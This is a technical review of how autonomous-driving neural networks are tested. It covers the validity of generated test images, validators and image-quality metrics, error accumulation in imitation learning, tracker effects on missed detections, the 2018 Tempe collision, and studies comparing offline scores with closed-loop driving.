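Suppose 10% of 1,000 generated images are invalid (q), and the network fails on 5% of the valid images (p) and 80% of the invalid ones (r). It then fails on 45 valid images and 80 invalid ones, so 64% of the failures are spurious. The recorded failure rate is 12.5%, two and a half times the rate on valid images. Even if only 2% of the images were invalid, about a quarter of the failures would be spurious.

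Invalid images make networks look more alike in reliability than they are. Suppose 10% of the generated images are invalid, and two networks both fail on 80% of those. If one network fails on 5% of the valid images and the other on 1%, their recorded failure rates are 12.5% and 8.9%, a ratio of 1.4 rather than 5.

A search for failures makes this worse. In the first example, 90% of all the images are valid, but if a search saves only the failures, just 36% of the saved images will be valid. The useful figure is therefore the validity rate among the failures, which can be far lower than the generator's overall rate.

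### What people see in generated images

Riccio and Tonella measured how many of the generated images that a classifier gets wrong are valid. They ran five test generators against classifiers of handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs, and kept only the misclassified images. They asked 220 people, recruited online, what the images showed. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped any image whose judges disagreed about its validity.

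DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter values inside a generative network, and DeepJanus alters a line drawing of the digit. In the table, "label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | Photographs: valid | Photographs: label kept |
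|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Sinvad's generated house numbers looked convincing, but only about 8% were both valid and correctly labelled. Its search looks for images that the classifier classifies as a different number, and it can easily produce one by changing the number in the image, which makes the original label wrong. A search that can alter the shape of a road could fail in the same way, by turning a straight road into a bend and then counting the network's turn as an error.

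The samples were small: 100 images per generator for the digits and house numbers, and 20 for the photographs. Each task used a single starting class, either the digit 5 or a pizza. Sinvad's 60% for photographs is based on only ten images, because the assessors disagreed about the other ten. None of the tasks involved driving, where it is harder for people to judge whether an image's label is still correct, because few could tell from a picture whether the right steering angle has changed from 5° to 8°.

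*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders using the same search method. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it.

The search makes random changes to a model's code and scores each resulting image. The score is the classifier's probability for the expected class minus its highest probability for any other class, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 0.5. A score below zero means the classifier is wrong. When the score stops falling, the search doubles the size of its changes. It also keeps every value within the range seen in the model's training, to avoid unrealistic images.

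The study used five classification tasks and 364 human assessors. Autoencoders and GANs did well on digits and house numbers. On more complex images, such as ImageNet's, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were valid and kept their label. Road scenes are complex too, which favours diffusion models, but the written prompts in this study also supplied the labels. An image generated from a prompt for a pizza, for example, should be classified as a pizza. The correct output for a driving network is a steering angle, which a prompt for a snowy street does not supply.

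### Automatic validators

Nobody can inspect every image by hand, so testers use programs to reject invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella tested two, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both use an autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test. An autoencoder reconstructs an image less accurately when it differs from the training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image may be invalid. SelfOracle, designed for driving, sets the error limit from the errors on ordinary training images. DAIV also needs a set of deliberately unsuitable images.

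The validators agreed with people on 78% of images, but this average combines results that show two opposite weaknesses. On the photographs, both validators accepted every image, including the six that the assessors had agreed were invalid. A program that never rejects anything would have matched their 87% accuracy there. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns to rebuild almost any texture, even in a meaningless picture.

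In the tests on house numbers, both validators rejected 46 black-and-white DeepJanus images that people could read easily, because the training images were in colour. A validator of this type checks whether an image resembles the training data, so it may reject a flawless picture of snow if the driving network was trained only on sunny images.

DeepRoad's input validation module has the same limitation. It uses VGGNet, an image classifier, to extract features of each image's content and style, and treats a new image as invalid if its features are too far from those of the training images. This check suits a car on the road, which could hand control back to the driver in conditions its network has never seen. It is less suitable for judging DeepRoad's own snow images, because they are meant to differ from the training data.

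A validator can instead compare each generated image with its original. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes one such validator, HiL-TV, built with a company that inspects power grids. The company wanted to make photographs from South Korea look as if they had been taken during a Canadian winter. Some of the generated images were complete white-outs in which no expert could have spotted a fault, and others had nonsensical snowflakes.

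HiL-TV calculates 13 measures of similarity between the two images, and a small classifier uses them to predict whether the change is valid. If the classifier is confident, HiL-TV accepts the prediction. A person labels a few of the remaining pairs, the classifier trains again, and the cycle repeats until no pairs are left. HiL-TV reached an average accuracy of 97% on the company's images and a public dataset. Without the human labels added during the cycle, accuracy was 7.5% lower on average. HiL-TV also trains on its own confident predictions, so an early mistake can reinforce itself.

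Baresi and colleagues compared their check on the road's shape with human judgements of 108 pairs of driving images. The check wrongly passed 3% and wrongly discarded 18%. That is a sensible balance, since replacing a discarded image takes only time, while an invalid image that passes can add a false failure.

### Whether image-quality scores help

Developers of generative models have their own measures of image quality. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A classifier called Inception converts each image into a list of features, and the formula compares the mean μ and the spread Σ of these features in the two sets:

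FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 5 and 2, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2, and a lower FID is better.

FID compares sets of images, not each generated image with its original. It doesn't use the steering labels, so shuffling them all would leave it unchanged. It can show that a set of generated images looks like real snow, but not whether a particular car in an original image is still there in the generated version.

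Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, checked whether such measures predict how driving networks behave. They used paired simulated and real images of 1,064 street scenes for YOLOv3, which detects vehicles, and of 197 views of an indoor track for DAVE-2, which steers a small model car. They trained CycleGAN and pix2pix, a GAN that learns from paired images, to make the simulated images realistic, and saved each GAN at three stages of training. They then measured how much each network's performance differed between the translated and real images.

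Every version of both GANs brought DAVE-2's steering error closer to its real-world level, but only the most fully trained CycleGAN produced images on which YOLOv3's detection errors matched those on real photographs.

The team tested 13 existing measures and two of its own. The more successful of its two, OC-TSS, uses a segmentation network to compare only the class that matters for the task, which is vehicles for YOLOv3 and road for DAVE-2. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the difference in prediction error. The Inception Score rates how confidently Inception classifies the generated images and how varied they are. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the same features as FID in a different way.

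| Measure | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| FID | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| KID | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| OC-TSS, CycleGAN images | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| OC-TSS, pix2pix images | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

The first three rows describe whole sets of images, with only six translated sets per task. With six points, a correlation below about 0.81 could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't establish that KID is better than FID. The OC-TSS correlations are based on individual images and are more reliable, but even the highest, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in error.

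The older measures for single images were not consistently related to error. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, for example, rates a translated image by how closely its pixels match those of the real image. A better rating was associated with a smaller error in lane keeping with CycleGAN, as it should be, but with a larger error in vehicle detection with pix2pix. Most pixels in a street scene belong to sky, buildings and road, so an image can match well overall and still have a badly drawn car.

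In a September lecture, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco (2026) still concludes that current measures do not align well with how driving software behaves, and calls for measures that account for an image's meaning.

### ORBIT: testing without true labels

Attaoui and Pastore designed ORBIT for simulators that cannot supply true labels. It uses the same kind of search as DESIGNATE, but looks for signs that the network is unreliable instead of comparing its output with a correct map, so wrong labels can't distort the results.

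Attaoui and Pastore tried four such signs on a network that labels terrain in images of Mars. The scores below are the median IoU averaged over the terrain classes. A low score on the generated images means that the search found hard cases. Before retraining, the network scored 0.44 on real images, and extra training on the original data alone raised this to 0.47.

| Search guided by | What the search looks for | Score on generated images | Score on real images after retraining |
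|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | The mirror image gets different labels | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Noise | Random noise changes the labels | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Surprise adequacy | Neuron outputs differ from those in training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Labels vary when random neurons are switched off | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| True labels (DESIGNATE) | The labels are wrong | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Nothing (random settings) | – | 0.64 | 0.49 |

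Flipping led to slightly harder images than the true labels did, while dropout uncertainty led to images barely harder than those from random settings. After retraining, the median score was only 0.01 higher for the flipping, noise and surprise versions than for random images. The gain was larger in the worst cases. With these three versions, 95% of real images scored above about 0.20, compared with 0.11 for random images.

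If a steering network steers 5° to the left for an image, it should steer 5° to the right for the flipped image. Like DeepRoad's rule, this tests only consistency, so a network that always steers straight ahead passes perfectly. The test also requires a network that can handle mirrored images, so Attaoui and Pastore trained a copy of their network further on flipped images and used that copy to guide the search.

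An erased rock can't cause a false failure under the flipping rule, because it is missing from both versions of the image. But the tester may believe that the network passed a test with a small rock when the image contained none. ORBIT may also still require labelling by hand. The experiment used the simulator's true labels to score and retrain the network, and engineers without such labels would have to draw them for the images that the search finds.

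### Checks a tester can make

A segmentation check compares the road and vehicles before and after translation. It is automatic and catches large omissions, but it can miss changes within a class. In Lambertenghi and Stocco's lane-keeping data, lane markings count as part of the road, so a translator could erase every marking without changing the road's outline. The segmentation network may also fail in heavy snow for the same reasons as the network under test, and the check will then discard some of the hardest images that are fair tests.

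Attaoui and colleagues say that only a person can determine whether a generated image matches its labels. The failures are the most useful images to show people. In the example with 125 recorded failures, suppose that assessors inspect a random 50 and judge 18 to be fair tests. An estimated 36% of the failures, or 45, are then genuine. The sampling error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true number is probably between 28 and 62. Assessors should also see the original image and say whether they would drive differently in the altered scene. They will still miss small changes in the correct steering angle, and inspecting failures can't reveal faults that the test missed because the translator removed the difficult object.

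Testers should also report the validity rate for each kind of weather next to the failure count. For TACTIC's street images, a single average over all five conditions would have hidden the difference between the good sunny and night images and the bad rain and daytime snow ones.

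## What an offline score can imply about driving

Even if every test image is valid and every label is correct, an offline score measures only a network's errors on individual images. A car's path also depends on the order of those errors and on how the rest of the driving system responds to them.

### Two networks with the same average error

If a car's front wheels point slightly away from straight ahead, its heading keeps changing and it drifts sideways faster and faster. For small angles,

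sideways distance = ½ × (v²/L) × δ × t²

where v is the speed, L is the distance between the axles, δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians and t is the time.

Suppose a car with a wheelbase of L = 2.7 metres travels along a straight road at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its network outputs 20 steering angles per second. Network A always turns the steering wheel 1.5° too far to the left. Network B's error alternates between 1.5° to the left and 1.5° to the right from one frame to the next. Both have an MAE and an RMSE of 1.5°, close to Chauffeur's MAE of 1.4°. If the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, the error at the front wheels is 0.1°, or 0.00175 radians.

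| Time | Network A: distance from the centre | Network B: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.13 m | 0.01 m |
| 2 s | 0.52 m | 0.01 m |
| 3 s | 1.16 m | 0.02 m |
| 4 s | 2.07 m | 0.03 m |

After 3.4 seconds, network A has drifted more than 1.5 metres off course, which Ul Haq and colleagues count as leaving the lane. A tester could distinguish the two networks by averaging their signed errors, which gives 1.5° for A and 0° for B. But a network that errs left for three seconds and then right for three seconds also averages 0°, and ends up 2.3 metres off course.

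The model leaves out feedback, but a real network may steer back towards the centre. Suppose a version of network A also turns the wheel 5° to the right for every metre that the car is left of the centre, and responds to the car's heading so that the car doesn't weave. The car then settles 0.3 metres from the centre, where the correction cancels the 1.5° error. The correction is zero on frames recorded from the centre of the lane, so an offline test gives both versions of network A the same score, although only one stays in its lane.

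Ul Haq and colleagues give the lack of accumulated error as the reason why their offline tests missed many failures.

### The quadratic bound

Steering networks usually learn by imitation, which means that training adjusts them to reproduce what a human driver did in recorded frames. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much a small error rate on such recordings can cost when the network takes control. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

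J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the network's expected total penalty over T steps, and J(π*) is the expert's. The penalty at each step is between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is outside its lane. The error rate ε is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert on the inputs the expert encounters.

Until its first mistake, the network drives exactly like the expert, so its inputs resemble the recordings and its chance of a mistake averages ε per step. The mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went, so the training data contain no examples of how to steer there. In the worst case, every remaining step then has a loss of 1. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can affect at most T steps, which gives a bound of T²ε.

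Suppose ε is 0.001 and the network makes 20 decisions per second. Over 100 steps, or five seconds, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average if no mistake led to another, while the bound allows 10. Over 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and 40. At 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, the bound reaches 1,000 mistakes, the most possible in that many steps, so it no longer rules anything out.

Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which each prediction depends on the previous one. Their formula for this example gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps at this error rate, roughly half the bound.

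The bound requires an error rate measured on the expert's own inputs, so a failure rate on foggy or adversarial images can't take its place. The bound also counts each action as either right or wrong. That works for deciding whether to brake, but a steering network almost never outputs exactly the human's angle, so its ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. An MAE in degrees can't replace ε because it isn't an error rate.

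### Better and worse cases than quadratic

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that a network's shortfall relative to the expert need not grow with the square of the task's length. The shortfall grows only in proportion to the length if the expert is deterministic, the same network acts at every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability. The proof also assumes that some setting of the network could match the expert exactly. In the paper's experiment with a simulated walking robot, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk.

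In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie object that such results need a kind of accuracy that is unattainable for continuous actions such as steering angles. They construct problems in which the system damps disturbances on its own and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even then, a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in operation can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The imitator doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, and copying the expert closely on the recorded inputs can make the system unstable elsewhere.

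These are worst cases. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that ordinary imitation works with limited accumulation of error if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of situations and the expert's actions stabilise the system. For driving, this suggests that recordings should include recoveries from off-centre positions as well as good lane-keeping.

Many robots now execute several predicted actions before using a new observation, a practice called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that error can grow as fast as 2^H over H steps, and that with chunks of k actions the worst case is still exponential, growing at least as fast as (k+1)^(H/k). For 12 steps and chunks of four, these expressions give 4,096 and 125, so chunking greatly reduces the possible growth.

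### What DAgger changes

Ross and colleagues proposed the training method DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to deal with accumulated error. DAgger first trains a network on the expert's recordings. The network then drives, and the expert provides the correct actions for the inputs the network encounters. DAgger adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the network and repeats. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method.

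Its guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the main term is 0.5 instead of 10. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

The term ε also now means the error rate on inputs produced largely by the networks' own driving. An offline test on human recordings doesn't measure this rate, so an ordinary offline score isn't a guarantee about driving even when recovery is easy. DAgger also can't help if no available network can learn the right actions for the new inputs.

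Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A simple linear model chose the steering five times per second from a tiny copy of the game image. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled frames per round, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds.

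A tester can use this idea by scoring a network on labelled frames from the network's own drives. But collecting those frames requires running the network in closed loop, and a retrained network may drive into different situations.

### How a tracker absorbs missed detections

In a modular stack, a tracker usually sits between the object detector and the planner. It links detections from successive frames and estimates each object's speed. If the detector misses a car for one frame, the tracker predicts the car's position and keeps the car on its list of objects. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommended setting for 30 frames per second, in which the tracker adds an object after six consecutive detections and deletes it after 60 frames without a detection.

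*The missing link* (2021) analyses a tracker with a shorter memory. A car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, and a lidar detector processes 10 frames per second. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, the car crashes if its braking is then interrupted for 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames.

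Suppose the detector misses 10% of frames and the misses are independent. The probability of nine misses in a row starting at a given frame is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The probability that the tracker drops the vehicle at some point in the 55 frames is about 4 in 100 million.

*The missing link* uses a more cautious calculation, which counts any 14 misses among the 55 frames even if they are not consecutive:

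P = Σ C(55, l) × pˡ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, for l from 14 to 55

Here p is the miss rate and C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames from 55. With p at 10%, the result is about 1 in 1,200. This overstates the danger, because 14 scattered misses would never make the tracker drop the vehicle.

### When misses come in runs

Errors in consecutive video frames are unlikely to be independent. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so whatever hid a vehicle in the first will probably hide it in the second. *The missing link* treats errors caused by rain as independent, but not errors caused by a car's reflective paint, because the paint affects every frame.

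Suppose a second detector also misses 10% of frames, but after each miss it has a 90% chance of missing the next frame. Its runs of misses last 10 frames on average.

| Detector | Recall | Chance of nine misses in a row during the approach | Chance of 14 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 90% | 0.000004% | Less than one in a trillion |
| Misses in runs | 90% | 23% | 13% |

The two detectors have the same recall, but the tracker is over five million times as likely to drop the vehicle with the second one. A run of 14 misses doesn't always cause a crash, because the outcome also depends on when the run starts. A tester could distinguish the detectors offline by running them on continuous video and recording the longest run of misses, which a test on unrelated images can't measure.

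*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) used simulations in which the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, was replaced with a program that hid the car ahead for random periods. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect, and the car could often avoid a collision at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

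How long a detection failure must last to be dangerous depends on the system. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing track of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

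A tracker's memory can also prolong an error. Jia and colleagues calculated that an attacker who erases an object must fool the detector for 60 frames in a row. If each attempt succeeded independently 98% of the time, the chance of fooling all 60 would be about 30%. They moved the object's box slightly to one side instead, so that the tracker gave it a false sideways speed. Three frames were enough for almost every attack to succeed. The tracker could then follow the false path for two seconds and ignore the real object for 0.2 seconds.

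### Errors that traffic makes harmless

Some errors do no harm even if they last. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a missed object that is still too far away to require emergency braking. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calls an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision. Missing a car that is pulling away, for instance, may not change that decision.

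One study estimates the collision rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. If a relevant error occurs once every 100,000 hours and the car spends 10% of its time in such situations, the estimate is one collision per million hours. From recorded traffic on German motorways, it found that an average of a million hours between collisions requires an error rate below 10⁻⁵.

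The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations occur independently. Heavy rain, for example, makes a vehicle harder to detect and lengthens the stopping distance, so the true collision rate may be higher than the estimate.

### The Tempe collision

Modest perception errors can also have serious effects because of how other components use the results. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving system recorded:

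| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
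| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision and needed about 42 metres to stop within the system's own braking limits. But each time the system changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It treated objects classed as "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

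The system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The system was also not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash it could no longer avoid.

The software was only one of the causes. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight and safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake even if it can only soften the impact.

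An offline test that counted any box around the woman as a detection would have scored the system as correct from 5.6 seconds onwards. A stricter test would have recorded the wrong classes, although "bicycle" is close to correct for someone pushing one. Neither test would have shown that the system erased her movement history when it changed her class.

Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced this type of failure in Apollo. Their program detected a jaywalking pedestrian perfectly in every frame but sometimes made the tracker treat the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of this error approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. In the car-following tests, by contrast, Apollo handled frequent short losses more easily than rare long ones, because the car ahead was already in its path. The same pattern of errors can therefore be harmless in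 one traffic situation and dangerous in another.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

A low offline error does not guarantee safe driving. Network A would pass an offline test with a 2.5° limit but would leave its lane in under four seconds. Apollo failed to brake for a pedestrian it had detected perfectly in every frame. Both are missed failures, meaning that the system passes the offline test but the vehicle fails.

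A low offline error is not necessary for staying in the lane either. If network B's alternating errors grew from 1.5° to 5°, it would fail the same test by a wide margin. The failure would be a false alarm, because the car would drift less than 9 centimetres in four seconds and stay in its lane.

These examples show that a network's offline score does not always match how well it drives, but they do not show how often this happens. An offline score could still predict driving well if most networks recover from small deviations and most of their large errors are dangerous. Experiments are needed to determine whether this holds for a particular network, vehicle and set of roads.

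## Offline and closed-loop results compared in simulators and on a scale car

Testing the same networks offline and in closed loop shows directly whether offline scores predict driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) did this with many networks in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* to see whether the two tests ranked them in the same order. Later studies compared the two tests' results scenario by scenario for two or three networks.

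### Forty-five networks in one simulator

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator on recordings of an automated driver that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The networks learned to copy its steering, given the camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection". They differed in the amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours), the number of layers and the details of training. The team tested each network at 11 stages of training, so many points in the comparison are the same network at different stages.

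The main driving test used a town and weather that were not in any network's training data. It consisted of 25 trips through traffic to a set destination. The networks controlled only the steering, and each was scored by the share of trips it completed. For the offline test, the team recorded the automated driver in the same conditions and calculated each network's MSE on the recordings.

For recordings from a single forward-facing camera, the correlation between error and driving success was 0.39, ignoring the sign, so error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. The correlation would be close to 1 if low error always went with good driving.

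The correlation rose to 0.54 when the team disturbed the automated driver's steering, so that the recordings also showed the driver recovering. With two extra cameras pointing 30° to the left and right, the correlation reached 0.77, which accounts for about 59% of the variation. The side cameras record roughly what a car would see if it were pointing the wrong way, so an offline test on these frames can measure whether a network steers back towards its lane.

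These figures leave out the half of the results with the highest offline errors, because Codevilla and colleagues wanted to focus on networks that performed well. Narrowing the range of scores usually lowers a correlation. The correlation of 0.39 therefore reflects how well the MSE ranks fairly good networks, and an offline test may be better at identifying very bad ones.

### Offline measures that did better

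A tester often has only recordings from one forward-facing camera, so the team also looked for a better measure than the MSE on those recordings.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Average squared error | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute error | Average error | 0.61 |
| Thresholded relative error | Share of frames with an error above a set fraction of the correct angle | 0.64 |
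| Classification error | Share of frames on which the network confuses left, straight and right | 0.65 |

Codevilla and colleagues also tried summing the signed errors over successive frames, each multiplied by the car's speed. This measure should separate networks A and B from the previous section, yet it predicted success no better than the plain absolute error, a result they call surprising. One possible reason is that the sum treats every drift as if the network would never correct it.

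They then tested whether an engineer could use offline scores to choose the best driver among several networks that differed in only one respect, such as the loss function. The network with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the network with the lowest MSE was the best in 6. Most comparisons involved three or four networks, and choosing at random would have succeeded nearly five times on average, so the MSE was little better than guessing. In one comparison, a network trained on five hours of driving had a lower MSE than one trained on 25 hours, but completed 60% of its trips, compared with 76% for the other. Some of the best drivers completed only one more trip than the runner-up, a difference of four percentage points.

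The relative measure is useful only for ranking. When the limit was set at 10% of the correct angle, every network in these comparisons exceeded it on at least 89% of frames, because the correct angle on a straight road is close to zero and almost any error is more than a tenth of it.

Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar prediction errors. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trips. The only clear difference in the recordings was that the first network made a large error during a turn, but the error was too brief to raise its average much. The team found a similar effect in real dashcam videos, on which three networks chose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. All three were correct on about 90% of straight sections, but their accuracy in turns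 ranged from 32% to 51%.

No offline score could predict every aspect of driving, because the closed-loop measures don't all correlate closely with each other. The average share of a trip that a network covered had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance it drove between infractions.

### Ninety scenarios tested twice

An engineer can't tell from a correlation across many networks whether an offline test would have caught a particular failure. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, studied this question with Autumn and Chauffeur, two of the Udacity networks, and concluded that offline testing is "more optimistic" than closed-loop testing. In the longer 2021 study, Ul Haq and colleagues added Komanda and used 90 scenarios, enough for every pair of scene attributes to occur together at least once.

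The study used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. For the offline test, the simulator generated a labelled sequence of images for each scenario, and a network failed if its MAE reached 2.5°. For the closed-loop test, the network drove the same scenario itself, and a drive counted as unsafe if the car strayed about one metre or more from the centre of its lane.

The three networks were trained on real video, so the team first checked whether they also worked on simulated images. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on simulated images was within 2.5° of the error on comparable real images in about 96% of the sequences. For Chauffeur, the difference was that small in only 66% of the sequences, and in the rest its error was higher on the simulated images.

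These are Chauffeur's results:

| | Passed offline | Failed offline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in closed loop | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Unsafe in closed loop | 57 | 15 | 72 |
| Total | 75 | 15 | 90 |

Offline testing flagged 15 of the 72 unsafe scenarios (21%) and missed the other 57. It raised no false alarms, so the two tests disagreed in 57 of the 90 scenarios (63.3%). For Autumn, offline testing flagged 36 of 76 unsafe scenarios, and the tests disagreed in 45.5% of all scenarios. For Komanda, it flagged 23 of 76, and the tests disagreed in 60.0%.

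Autumn and Komanda had one false alarm each, both close to the limits. In one, the average error was 2.6° and the car strayed 1.00 metre; in the other, 2.7° and 1.04 metres. Ul Haq and colleagues found that both roads were short and that the cars would have strayed further on longer ones.

An offline failure was a reliable sign of danger, since 74 of the 76 offline failures were also unsafe in closed loop. But 83% of all runs were unsafe, so scenarios flagged at random would have been unsafe five times out of six. There were also too few safe scenarios to establish that false alarms are rare. Chauffeur had no false alarms in 18 safe scenarios, but its true rate could still be as high as about 15%.

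Ul Haq and colleagues also calculated a rank correlation between the average error and the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane, which needs no pass/fail threshold. The correlation was below 0.5 for all three networks. It may be weak partly because the distance measure is capped at 1.5 metres, so a car that just crosses the line gets the same value as one that leaves the road entirely.

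### Where the 2.5° limit comes from

The number of missed failures depends on the steering error allowed in offline testing. Ul Haq and colleagues set the limit at about 2.5°, the error that would take a car travelling at 30 km/h one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time.

A car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds at that speed. The limit fits a car driving in a straight line at 2.5° to the road, which would move 22.5 × sin 2.5° = 0.98 metres sideways over that distance. A steady steering error has a different effect, shown in the table for the example car from the previous section, using the drift formula given there.

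| What the 2.5° measures | Distance off centre after 2.7 s | Error that would give one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the car | 0.98 m | 2.5° |
| Angle of the front wheels | 4.1 m | 0.6° |
| Angle of the steering wheel | 0.27 m | 9.2° |

If the networks output front-wheel angles, the limit is about four times too loose and causes some of the missed failures. If they output steering-wheel angles, it is almost four times too strict. In either case, one limit can't suit every speed, because the drift grows with the square of the speed. The same error takes a car four times as far off centre at 60 km/h as at 30 km/h.

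In one of the missed failures, the network's error stayed below 1° on every frame, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. At 30 km/h, a steady error of 1° at the front wheels would take a car 1.6 metres off centre in 2.7 seconds.

Ul Haq and colleagues point out that halving the limit would change the counts but still leave many disagreements. It would not change the rank correlations.

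### The search for safe shortcuts

If testers knew in advance when the offline test and the simulation would agree, they could skip the simulation in those cases. Ul Haq and colleagues tried to find such conditions. They first used a random forest, a standard statistical method, to pick out the scene attributes most closely linked to agreement or disagreement. Next, they used a rule-learning program to turn these attributes into if-then rules. They then ran more scenarios for each rule until the margin of error on its accuracy was about 10 percentage points.

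| Network | Condition | Predicted result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Dashed line at the kerb | Disagree | 61% |
| Autumn | Curved road | Disagree | 95% |
| Autumn | Any other scene | Agree | 61% |
| Chauffeur | Fog lights on | Agree | 58% |
| Chauffeur | Straight road with paved surroundings | Agree | 71% |
| Chauffeur | Curved road | Agree | 55% |
| Chauffeur | Any other scene | Disagree | 76% |
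| Komanda | Rain and no buildings | Agree | 59% |
| Komanda | Any other scene | Disagree | 67% |

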